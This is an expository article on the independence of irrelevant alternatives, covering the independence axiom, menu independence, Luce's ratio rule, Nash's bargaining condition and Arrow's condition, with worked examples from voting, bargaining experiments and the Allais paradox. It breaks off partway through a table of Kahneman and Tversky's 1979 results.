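# Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: How People Violate It and What That Means for Collective Choice

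## Choices, lotteries and group decisions: the basic ideas

Economists, psychologists and political theorists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several related conditions on choice. The shared idea is that a choice between two things should not depend on a third. The usual illustration is a story, perhaps apocryphal, about the Columbia University philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple pie or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she returns to say there is also cherry pie, he switches to blueberry. The desserts vary between tellings. In *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?*, he switches from lemon tart to apple pie when he hears there is ice cream.

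If he had switched to cherry, his choice would have been easy to understand. It seems wrong because apple and blueberry were both available each time, yet he switched between them after hearing about a pie he does not want. If the first order shows that he prefers apple to blueberry, the second shows the reverse. His switch might still make sense. Perhaps he thinks that a kitchen offering three fruit pies is more likely to make a good blueberry pie, in which case the cherry pie was relevant as evidence about the blueberry. Some real choices that look like his may have an explanation of this kind, and it is not always easy to tell which.

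### Orderings, menus and choice rules

A *preference ordering* is a ranking of options from better to worse, perhaps with ties. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, gives the two properties that preferences must have to form such a ranking. First, any two options must be comparable, meaning that the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Second, preferences must be transitive, so that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple has no preference ordering, because whichever pie is ranked first, they prefer another one to it.

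A *menu* is the set of options available to a person or group on a given occasion. In Arrow's account of rational choice, the chooser ranks every conceivable option before knowing the menu, then takes the highest-ranked option on it. Arrow points out that what the chooser would take from each pair of options therefore determines the choice from any larger menu.

A *choice rule* assigns to each menu the option that the person takes from it, whether or not the choices make sense together. Three pies give four menus with more than one option, the three pairs and the full set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice rules. The pies can be ranked without ties in only six ways, and each ranking produces one rule, so the other 18 rules come from no such ranking. Morgenbesser's is among the 18, whatever he would have chosen from the two pairs that include cherry. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler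 (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who knows what someone chooses from every menu and nothing else about the person. They suggest that the observer would look first for a single ordering that explains all the choices, though none exists for Morgenbesser's.

### Lotteries and expected utility

Many options have uncertain results, and decision theorists represent these as *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) gives the example of a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. Mr Smith holds a lottery, which Nash calls an "anticipation", with a one-half chance of each car. A Buick for certain is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability one.

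*Mixing* two lotteries means making them the prizes in another lottery. For lotteries *A* and *B* and a probability *p*, the mixture *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* gives *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise. For example, if *A* is Smith's coin toss and *B* is no car, then in an equal mixture one coin decides whether he gets a car, and if he does, a second coin decides which one. He has a quarter chance of a Buick, a quarter chance of a Cadillac and a half chance of nothing.

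To compute an *expected utility*, attach a number to each outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up. Suppose that for Smith no car has utility 0, a Buick 6 and a Cadillac 10. The coin toss between the two cars is then worth

½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8,

which beats the 6 of a certain Buick, so Smith takes the coin toss. The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. The 6 carries information: it means that Smith finds a certain Buick exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of a Cadillac with nothing otherwise. Multiplying all his numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, would represent the same preferences, as Nash notes. This freedom causes trouble for anyone who wants to add up the utilities of different people, because Smith's 6 and his neighbour's 6 sit on separate scales.

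Now mix both of Smith's options, half and half, with no car. The coin toss falls from 8 to 4 and the Buick from 6 to 3. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 1, but it cannot change sign, because the no-car half adds the same amount to each side. For any lotteries *A*, *B* and *C*, and any *p* above zero,

[*p* u(*A*) + (1 − *p*) u(*C*)] − [*p* u(*B*) + (1 − *p*) u(*C*)] = *p* [u(*A*) − u(*B*)].

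Anyone who maximises expected utility therefore obeys the *independence axiom*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. The third lottery is loosely similar to the cherry pie in the story, but cherry pie was another option Morgenbesser could have ordered, whereas *C* is something that may happen to Smith whichever option he picks.

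### Profiles and aggregation rules

When several people must decide together, the raw material is a *preference profile*, a list of every individual's ranking of the options. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into a group ranking or a group choice. Take three people and three options, with this profile:

- Person 1 ranks *A* above *B* above *C*.
- Person 2 ranks *B* above *C* above *A*.
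- Person 3 ranks *C* above *A* above *B*.

In 1950, Arrow suggested disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three options. If the group decides each pair by majority vote, *A* beats *B* with the votes of persons 1 and 3, *B* beats *C* with the votes of persons 1 and 2, and *C* beats *A* with the votes of persons 2 and 3. Each person has a consistent ordering, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this in 1785.

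Clubs often vote by points instead, which always yields a ranking. Arrow's example has four candidates, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. A first place earns 4 points, a second 3, a third 2 and a fourth 1. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and voter 3 ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Then *y* drops out, and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points.

| Candidate | Points with four candidates | Points without *y* |
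|---|---|---|
| *x* | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |
| *y* | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | (withdrawn) |
| *z* | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| *w* | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |

*x* wins when *y* is in the race but ties with *z* when *y* is removed. All three voters rank *y* below *x*, and none has changed any opinion.

Something similar can happen under the most common voting rule, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?* gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000. George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes over Al Gore, while Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488 votes there. We can't know how the election would have gone without Nader, but most of his voters probably preferred Gore to Bush, and a net gain for Gore of 538 votes, roughly one for every 180 that Nader received,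 would have reversed the result.

A group can thus behave like Morgenbesser even if none of its members does. This behavior comes from the aggregation rule, and it may not be a fault. If the members' own preferences reverse as the menu changes, a different problem arises, because it is unclear which profile of preferences the rule should use.

### How the idea entered four theories

The oldest of the four theories concerns lotteries. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from a few assumptions about preference. Their result depends on the independence axiom, but they did not list it among those assumptions. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes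 of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. This makes sense only if replacing a lottery in any mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture's value unchanged, which is one version of the axiom. Norman Dalkey noticed this in 1949, but his observation received little attention, and Edmond Malinvaud published the first explanation in 1952.

By then the axiom had appeared twice in the same 1950 issue of the journal *Econometrica*, in an article by the economist Jacob Marschak and in Nash's article on bargaining. Marschak had been discussing it with colleagues, but Nash seems to have reached it alone, as Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) argue from letters and personal communications. Wakker (2015) asked Nash about it in 1998 and reports, in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence*, that Nash had supposed the condition was common knowledge.

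Nash's article also contains a second condition of the same family, which applies to two people who can gain by cooperating and must agree on how. In his example, Bill and Jack swap possessions. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, and no other available deal gives a larger product of the two gains. Bill also owns a box, which he keeps. Suppose a parent now forbids him to trade it. This rules out some deals but not the one they chose, so under Nash's condition they should still choose it. He argues that two people who think a bargain fair among many possibilities should be willing to rule out some of the others in advance. Maximising the product of the gains is the only solution that satisfies this condition and two others, which require that no other available deal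 would make both people better off and that equally placed bargainers be treated equally.

Nash gave that condition no name. The phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" appears in Arrow's article of the same year as the title of his Condition 3, and he kept the condition in the book that followed, *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). To argue for it, he imagines an election in which a candidate dies after voters have submitted their rankings. Arrow thinks the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and use the rankings of the others, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. This example is very close to the pies, but the condition he wrote down is slightly different. It says that if every individual ranks the available options as before, the group must choose as before, even if the individuals' views of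 anything else have changed. Arrow himself observes that the condition assumes a fixed set of alternatives, although the set changes in both the dead candidate example and the points vote. Readers have been working to separate the two ideas ever since.

The idea is older than the phrase. McLean (1995), in *Independence of irrelevant alternatives before Arrow*, goes back to Condorcet and his contemporary Borda. Later writers also used the phrase for Nash's condition. Peters and Wakker (1991), for example, do so in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* and treat Nash as the source.

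The fourth theory came from psychology. People do not always choose the same thing from the same menu, so R. Duncan Luce, in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), worked with probabilities of choice. His condition is that the odds of choosing one option over another are the same in every menu that offers both. If a diner chooses apple pie 60 per cent of the time, blueberry 30 and cherry 10, the odds of apple over blueberry are two to one. Under Luce's condition, they stay two to one when the cherry pie runs out, so the diner chooses apple 67 per cent of the time and blueberry 33.

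Statisticians rely on this condition whenever they fit the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice among several options. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, gives the example of an election with a runoff. Suppose 45 per cent of voters pick Left in the first round, 35 per cent pick Right and 20 per cent pick somebody else. If the odds between Left and Right stay the same in the runoff, Left wins with about 56 per cent. If everyone in the remaining 20 per cent prefers Right, Left loses with 45 per cent. In that case the odds change greatly even though no voter's ranking has changed. An experimenter who compares the shares of two groups can therefore mistake differences between people for inconsistency within them.

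So a person can break one of these conditions and keep another. Somebody might violate the independence axiom while ranking all lotteries in one steady order and taking the best from every menu. Morgenbesser's blueberry order involves no lotteries, so that axiom doesn't apply to it. When experimenters report that people violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, we first need to know which condition failed. We also need to know how often it fails, and whether it fails outside questions designed to produce the violation. The cause matters too, because a slip of attention and a sensible inference about the kitchen would call for different treatment. Arrow proved that no aggregation rule for three or more options can meet a short list of conditions that includes his own independence condition, but he assumed that every individual has a settled ordering. If people's orderings are not settled,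 we need to ask whether the violations matter when somebody combines their preferences and, if so, which of a person's conflicting choices should count.

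## Five independence conditions and how they differ

Each of the five conditions compares two situations and requires something to be the same in both. They differ in what changes between the situations and in what must stay the same.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Independence axiom | Both lotteries become part of a mixture with the same third lottery | A person's preference between the two |
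| Menu independence | Options that the person did not choose leave the menu | The person's choice |
| Ratio rule | Other options join or leave the menu | The odds of choosing one option over another |
| Nash's bargaining condition | Agreements that the bargainers did not reach become impossible | Their agreement |
| Arrow's independence condition | Individuals change their rankings of other options | The group's ranking of two options |

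### The independence axiom

Write *A* ≿ *B* when a person finds lottery *A* at least as good as lottery *B*. The axiom is that for all lotteries *A*, *B* and *C*, and every probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1,

if *A* ≿ *B*, then *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≿ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

Fishburn and Wakker give two other versions, one for strict preference and one for indifference. Marschak and Nash both used the indifference version in 1950. All three versions are equivalent for anyone who ranks all lotteries and whose preferences don't jump when a probability changes slightly.

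The usual argument for the axiom is that only one branch of a mixture happens. The value of one thing in a bundle can depend on the others, as a left shoe is worth more to somebody who also gets the right one. But the holder of a mixture gets either *A* or *C*, never both, so *C* cannot make *A* more or less useful. The economist Paul Samuelson hesitated to accept the axiom until 1950, when, by his own account, brooding over the words "mutually exclusive" won him over. Many of the people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments nonetheless made choices that violated the axiom.

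### Menu independence

Let *c*(*T*) be the option that a person takes from menu *T*, and let *S* be a smaller menu that results from removing some of the options in *T*. Menu independence is the condition that

if *c*(*T*) is in *S*, then *c*(*S*) = *c*(*T*).

Under this condition, a diner's order stays the same if the kitchen runs out of something the diner was not going to order. Morgenbesser violates it because his choice between apple and blueberry depends on whether cherry is available.

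The statistician Herman Chernoff published a condition of this kind in 1954, and the economist Amartya Sen later called it property alpha. It allows for ties. If *C*(*T*) is the set of options a person would be content to take from *T*, then every option in *C*(*T*) that is still available in the smaller set *S* must also be in *C*(*S*). *C*(*S*) may include other options too.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008) point out in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that a person who takes exactly one option from every menu satisfies menu independence exactly when a single ranking explains all of their choices. If a ranking explains the choices, menu independence holds because the top-ranked option stays on top when others are removed. Conversely, if menu independence holds, we can build the ranking by offering the person everything, listing what they take, removing it, and repeating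 with the rest until nothing is left. For any menu, let *x* be the option on it that comes highest on the list. When the person took *x*, everything on that menu was still on offer, so by menu independence they also take *x* from the menu. Of the 24 possible choice rules for three pies, therefore, only the six that come from rankings satisfy the condition.

People who violate menu independence can still be choosing methodically. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a traveller who crosses out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then compares the remaining hotels by a more complicated method. Suppose hotel *B* has more stars and a lower price than hotel *C*, and in the later comparisons the traveller prefers *A* to *B* but *C* to *A*. With all three on the list, the traveller crosses out *C* and books *A*. If *B* is full, the traveller keeps *C* on the list and books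 it. Whether *B* is available therefore changes the choice between *A* and *C*, even though the traveller books *B* in neither case.

### Whether the axiom underlies menu independence

A person can satisfy the independence axiom without satisfying menu independence, or the reverse, though writers often treat the axiom as the source of menu independence. People who maximise expected utility satisfy both.

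The axiom can fail alone for a car buyer who has the same utilities as Smith (0 for no car, 6 for a Buick and 10 for a Cadillac) but does not weight them by the probabilities themselves. This buyer gives a chance *p* of winning a car the weight *w*(*p*) = *p*/(2 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* unless the car is certain or impossible. This is a simple case of *rank-dependent utility*, a theory that John Quiggin introduced in 1982. With several prizes, *w* applies to the probability of getting a given prize or a better one, so a prize's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes.

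The buyer compares a Buick for certain with a 70 per cent chance of a Cadillac:

Buick for certain: 1 × 6 = 6

70 per cent chance of a Cadillac: 0.7/1.3 × 10 = 5.38

The Buick is better. Now mix both options, half and half, with no car:

50 per cent chance of a Buick: 0.5/1.5 × 6 = 2.00

35 per cent chance of a Cadillac: 0.35/1.65 × 10 = 2.12

The preference has reversed, which violates the independence axiom. But the buyer gives each lottery a number that is the same in every menu and always chooses the lottery with the highest number, so the buyer cannot violate menu independence.

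For the reverse case, consider a farmer who must choose among three crops without knowing whether the summer will be dry or wet, or how likely either is. The farmer tries to *minimise maximum regret*. A crop's regret in a given summer is the gap between its utility and that of the best crop on the menu in that summer. The farmer finds each crop's largest regret and plants the crop whose largest regret is smallest.

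| Crop | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Largest regret when only *A* and *B* are on offer | Largest regret when all three are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 10 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| *B* | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| *C* | 0 | 12 | (not on offer) | 10 |

The farmer plants *A* when the seed merchant stocks only *A* and *B*, but plants *B* when the merchant also stocks *C*. With *C* available, anyone who planted *A* would miss out on much more in a wet summer, which is enough to make the farmer switch to *B*. If only *B* and *C* were available, the farmer would plant *C*. The farmer therefore chooses *B* from all three crops, despite rejecting it when the only alternative is *A* or *C*.

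The same farmer obeys the independence axiom, or rather its natural extension to options whose results depend on an unknown state. Mix every crop on the menu with some lottery *D*, keeping each crop with probability *p*. Suppose that in a dry summer the best crop has utility *m*, some other crop has *u*, and *D* has *d*. After the mixing, the regret of that other crop is

[*pm* + (1 − *p*)*d*] − [*pu* + (1 − *p*)*d*] = *p*(*m* − *u*).

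The *d* terms cancel, so every regret in both summers is multiplied by *p*, and the crop with the smallest maximum regret does not change.

Expected utility is therefore menu independent because it assumes that a person has one ranking of all the options, whatever the menu. The independence axiom further restricts what that ranking can be. Evidence that people violate the axiom is no evidence that they would switch between apple and blueberry pie when the menu changes, and people who do switch may still satisfy the axiom.

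### The ratio rule and regularity

For choices that vary from one occasion to the next, let P(*x* | *S*) be the probability that a person takes *x* from menu *S*. The ratio rule is Luce's condition that for any menu *S* containing *x* and *y*,

P(*x* | *S*) / P(*y* | *S*) = P(*x* | {*x*, *y*}) / P(*y* | {*x*, *y*}),

provided that none of these probabilities is zero. Put differently, every option has a fixed weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight on the menu. The diner who orders apple 60 per cent of the time, blueberry 30 and cherry 10 has weights of 6, 3 and 1.

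Regularity is a weaker requirement. If menu *S* is part of a larger menu *T*, then

P(*x* | *S*) ≥ P(*x* | *T*).

Regularity requires that adding options never raise the probability of choosing *x*. The ratio rule implies regularity, because a new option adds its weight to the total and leaves the weight of *x* unchanged. But regularity can hold when the ratio rule fails, as in the runoff election where all the eliminated candidates' voters move to Right. Regularity holds there because neither Left nor Right had a larger share in the first round than in the runoff.

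Regularity also extends menu independence to uncertain choices. When every choice probability is 0 or 1, regularity means that if a person always chooses an option from a menu, they must still always choose it when other options are removed. The attraction effect has drawn so much attention because it violates regularity, whereas many other effects of added options violate only the ratio rule.

There is a further complication for anyone reading the experimental literature. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a long review of the evidence on choice, use the name "independence from irrelevant alternatives" for an ordinal version of Luce's condition. It concerns which probability is larger and ignores by how much. For any options *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*,

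if P(*x* | {*x*, *z*}) ≥ P(*y* | {*y*, *z*}), then P(*x* | {*x*, *w*}) ≥ P(*y* | {*y*, *w*}).

The ordinal version of independence requires that if people choose *x* over one rival at least as often as they choose *y* over it, the same must hold for any other rival. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that this is equivalent to a strong form of transitivity. Under that condition, if people choose *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, they choose *x* over *z* at least as often as they make either of those choices. Rieskamp and colleagues prefer to test the ordinal version because a slight change in the strength of a preference is enough to violate the ratio rule, while violating the ordinal version requires an order to reverse.

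The ratio rule also implies the ordinal version, since the option with the larger weight does better against every rival. But the ordinal version neither implies regularity nor follows from it. A 1985 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, described in the review, shows that choices can violate the ordinal version without violating regularity. Participants chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and their pay depended on the results. Both gambles were worth nothing on average, but the standard deviation was 5 cents for the safer one and 50 cents for the riskier one. Against a sure loss of 1 cent, participants took the safer gamble 75 per cent of the time and the riskier one 56 per cent. Against a sure gain of 1 cent, the order reversed, with figures of 30 and 50 per cent.

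We can explain the reversal if the value people see in a gamble fluctuates, and fluctuates more for riskier gambles. The safer gamble nearly always seems worth about nothing, which is better than losing a cent and worse than gaining one. The riskier gamble sometimes seems much better than either and sometimes much worse, so the cent hardly changes how often people choose it. People who choose whatever seems best at the moment can therefore violate the ordinal version, but they always satisfy regularity, because an option that seems best out of three also seems better than each of the other two.

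The ordinal version can also hold while regularity fails. Suppose a diner picks apple pie over blueberry 52 per cent of the time, blueberry over cherry 52 per cent, and apple over cherry 54 per cent. Offered all three, the diner picks apple 60 per cent of the time, blueberry 25 and cherry 15. The order of the pies is the same throughout, so the ordinal version holds. Regularity fails because the diner picks apple more often when both other pies are available than when only one is.

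Rieskamp and colleagues also equate the ordinal version with Sen's property alpha in a footnote, though regularity is much closer to alpha. A report that people violate "independence from irrelevant alternatives" may therefore mean that the odds of choosing one option over another changed slightly, that the order of two options reversed, or that a new option made an old one more popular.

### Nash's condition and its tests

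Nash represents a bargaining problem as a set *T* of pairs of utilities, one pair for each agreement open to the two people, together with the utilities they would get without an agreement. Let *F*(*T*) be the agreement they reach. His condition is that for any smaller set *S* within *T*,

if *F*(*T*) is in *S*, then *F*(*S*) = *F*(*T*).

This is menu independence with a pair of people in place of one chooser, but the menus are different. Bargainers can toss a coin between any two possible agreements, so a bargaining set contains all the mixtures of its members and can never consist of just a few separate points.

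The restriction weakens the condition. Peters and Wakker show that bargainers who satisfy it behave as if they had a group preference between any two agreements and always chose the agreement they preferred to all others. But this group preference can be cyclic. In their example, the pair prefers each of four agreements to the next and the last to the first. Menu independence rules out such a cycle for a single person choosing among pies, because someone could offer exactly the pies in the cycle. Offering the four agreements, however, also means offering every mixture of them, and the pair can settle on a mixture. Cycles are impossible for two people if they also leave no joint gain unused and if small changes in the set of agreements never cause a jump in the outcome. For three or more people, cycles are possible even under these conditions.

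The condition is also less obviously reasonable for two people than for one. *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) describes two members of a gourmet club who get a discount only if they order the same dish. One ranks steak first, then roast beef, then shrimp, and the other has the reverse order. If the restaurant has only steak and roast beef, they might easily end up with steak. If it also has shrimp, roast beef is the natural compromise. By Nash's argument, the two should be willing to rule out shrimp in advance. But the shrimp lover has reason to refuse, because giving up shrimp entitles them to ask the other to give up steak.

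Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in the early 1970s that takes account of what each side gives up. They replaced Nash's condition with *monotonicity*, which requires that if the set of possible agreements grows but the most one person could hope for stays the same, the other person does not end up worse off. Together with Nash's other conditions, monotonicity gives a different solution, in which both people get the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for.

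Nydegger and Owen tested the two against each other with 60 male undergraduates in 30 pairs. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide and would get nothing further unless they agreed. All ten split it equally. Another ten pairs had the same task, except that one player could not receive more than 60 cents. Under Nash's condition, the cap is irrelevant because the equal split is still possible. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, the players should divide the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is now 60 cents and a dollar. That ratio of 3 to 5 gives the capped player 37.5 cents and the other 62.5. All ten of these pairs also split the dollar equally.

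The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other. Multiplying one player's utilities by a constant doesn't change how the chips are divided under Nash's solution or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so both predict 30 chips each, or 60 cents for one player and 30 for the other. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the player who got 2 cents per chip and 40 to the other, so both earned 40 cents. Each pair gave up 10 cents in total, compared with Nash's solution, to earn equal amounts.

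The result with the cap supports Nash's condition over monotonicity less strongly than Nydegger and Owen thought. People who just want an equal split will ignore the cap, whatever they think about irrelevant alternatives in general. Equal splits also do not violate monotonicity. Without the cap, the most the uncapped player could get is still a dollar, and the capped player still gets 50 cents, so nobody is worse off. The result does contradict the full Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but that solution also assumes that the scale of utility is irrelevant, and the poker chip result is evidence against that assumption.

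Later work fits this reading. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found support for both Nash's condition and monotonicity, but found that the assumption about scales failed. Some participants insisted on equal division even in very unequal circumstances, and accepted less than they could have had without an agreement.

Nash's condition does fail in other experiments. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) varied how much money pairs would lose by insisting on equality. Many pairs chose an unequal agreement over an equal one because it earned them more in total, and more did so as one player's payoff from the unequal agreement rose. The paper also found a compromise effect, which violates Nash's condition: pairs chose an agreement more often when it lay between two others. The condition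 seems to hold when an equal split is obvious and costs the pair little money, and to be less reliable when the bargainers have to look for a middle ground.

### Arrow's condition

Arrow's condition concerns aggregation rules, and it compares two preference profiles for the same people and the same options. Let *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ be the individuals' rankings in one profile and *R*₁′, …, *R*ₙ′ their rankings in another, and let *R* and *R*′ be the group rankings that the rule produces from them. For any options *x* and *y*,

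if *R*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ′ agree about *x* and *y* for every individual *i*, then *R* and *R*′ agree about *x* and *y*.

*How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (Blin, 1976) suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name, because only people's rankings change, not the menu.

The points method of voting that Arrow used as an example, now known as the *Borda count*, violates this condition. Suppose five voters rank three candidates, and a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Three voters rank them *A*, *B*, *C* and two rank them *B*, *C*, *A*, so *B* beats *A* by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters switch to *B*, *A*, *C*, then *A* beats *B* by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed their ranking of *A* against *B*.

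| Candidate | Points when two voters rank *B*, *C*, *A* | Points when the same two rank *B*, *A*, *C* |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| *B* | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| *C* | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

*B* wins in the first case and *A* in the second. In both, the same three voters prefer *A* to *B* and the same two prefer *B* to *A*. The two voters have changed only how they rank *A* against *C*, and *C* has no chance of winning.

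If these voters' honest ranking is *B*, *A*, *C*, they are tempted to rank *A* last, which would elect *B*. Condorcet raised this problem when the French Academy of Sciences adopted Borda's method, and Borda replied, "My system is only for honest men". Blin thinks that resistance to such tactics is the strongest reason to require Arrow's condition. If the group's ranking of *A* and *B* depends only on how people rank those two, a voter cannot change it by misreporting where they rank *C*.

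In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than it needs to be. Voters who place *C* between *B* and *A* may care more about the difference between *B* and *A* than voters who put the two side by side, and a rule that satisfies Arrow's condition has to ignore this information. Maskin's weaker version, which the Borda count satisfies, lets the group's ranking of two candidates depend on how many others each voter places between them.

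Around 1970, several people noticed that Arrow's story of the dead candidate does not illustrate his condition, because the menu shrinks in the story. In 1973, Paramesh Ray published an article on the differences between Arrow's condition, Luce's and others with similar names. Few people took notice, according to Salles (2022) in *The possibility of generalized social choice functions*. Salles thinks Arrow himself believed that his condition and the shrinking menu were formally related. By constructing rules that satisfy one condition and not the other, Salles shows that Arrow's condition and Nash's are logically independent for group choices.

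One of these rules nearly makes person 1 a dictator. The group adopts person 1's ranking, except when everybody else has exactly the reverse ranking, in which case it adopts theirs. The group always has a single ranking and chooses the highest available option in it, so removing an option it did not choose never changes its choice. Suppose person 1 ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c*, person 2 ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, and person 3 ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. The group follows person 1 and puts *a* above *b*. If person 3 switches to *c*, *b*, *a*, the exception applies and the group puts *b* above *a*. This violates Arrow's condition, because nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*.

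Salles's other rule does the opposite. The group keeps an option unless everyone prefers another available option to it. The choice depends only on how people rank the available options, as Arrow's condition requires. Suppose one person ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. The group keeps *a* and *c* and drops *b*, because both people prefer *a* to *b*. If *a* becomes unavailable, the group keeps both *b* and *c*. When ties are possible, Nash's condition requires the group to keep exactly those earlier choices that are still available. The rule violates this condition because only *c* should remain. It satisfies Chernoff and Sen's version, which requires only that *c* still be among the options kept.

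Another of Salles's examples, an ordinary election, shows the difference more clearly. Seven people each vote for their favorite candidate. Three rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, so *a* wins with three votes. If *c* withdraws and everybody votes again, *b* wins by four votes to three. The new vote depends only on how people rank *a* and *b*. A society that held a fresh vote for every set of options would therefore meet the condition as Arrow printed it in 1950, which is about choices from the options available, but its winners could still change when losers dropped out. Arrow's framework excludes such a society because he also requires all of the group's choices to come from a single ranking. Together, the two requirements prevent a losing candidate's death from changing the winner.

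This protection assumes that voters' rankings stay the same when a candidate joins or leaves. Blin notes that if they don't, changing the menu also changes the profile, and the presence of a candidate who cannot win becomes relevant.

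## What Kahneman and Tversky found about the independence axiom

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built on earlier work showing that people violate the independence axiom, including a problem by the French economist Maurice Allais. In *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953), Allais posed two choices between lotteries with prizes in millions of francs, when 100 million francs were worth about 285,000 dollars. The statistician Leonard Savage later presented the lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets, which makes them easy to compare.

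| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *B* | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| *C* | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| *D* | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People choose between *A* and *B*, and then between *C* and *D*. Allais thought that a very prudent person would take *A*, which guarantees a fortune. The same person might well take *D* over *C*, since neither is safe and *D* offers five times as much for nearly the same chance of winning.

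No set of utilities can justify both choices. Taking *A* over *B* means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking *D* over *C* means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which is the reverse of what the choice of *A* requires.

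So far this is a contradiction with expected utility as a whole. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, spells out the step that leads to the independence axiom. Let *L* be a lottery that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. All four lotteries are then mixtures:

*A* = 0.11 (100 million) + 0.89 (100 million)

*B* = 0.11 *L* + 0.89 (100 million)

*C* = 0.11 (100 million) + 0.89 (nothing)

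*D* = 0.11 *L* + 0.89 (nothing)

Under the axiom, the 0.89 part cannot affect either choice, because it is the same in *A* and *B*, and the same in *C* and *D*. Anyone who prefers 100 million to *L* should therefore choose *A* and *C*, and anyone who prefers *L* should choose *B* and *D*.

Allais meant this problem as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not as an experiment. By the time of a conference in Paris in May 1952, most of his opponents had already stopped claiming that expected utility describes how real people choose, and Samuelson told the meeting that it was of little use for that purpose. Around the same time, Savage, one of the theory's leading defenders, violated it when Allais gave him one or more problems of this kind. Allais then gave a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and members of his seminar. On this problem, 46 per cent of respondents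 violated expected utility, a result he did not publish until 1979.

### The 1979 experiments

Kahneman and Tversky published *Prospect Theory* in 1979 in *Econometrica*, the journal that had printed Allais's article. Their respondents were students and university faculty, who had to imagine that they really faced each hypothetical choice. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, when the typical Israeli family's net income was about 3,000 pounds a month.

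Kahneman and Tversky used more ordinary sums in their version of Allais's problem to show that the effect does not depend on very large ones. Seventy-two people answered each question.

| Question | Options | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Problem 2 | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
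| | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

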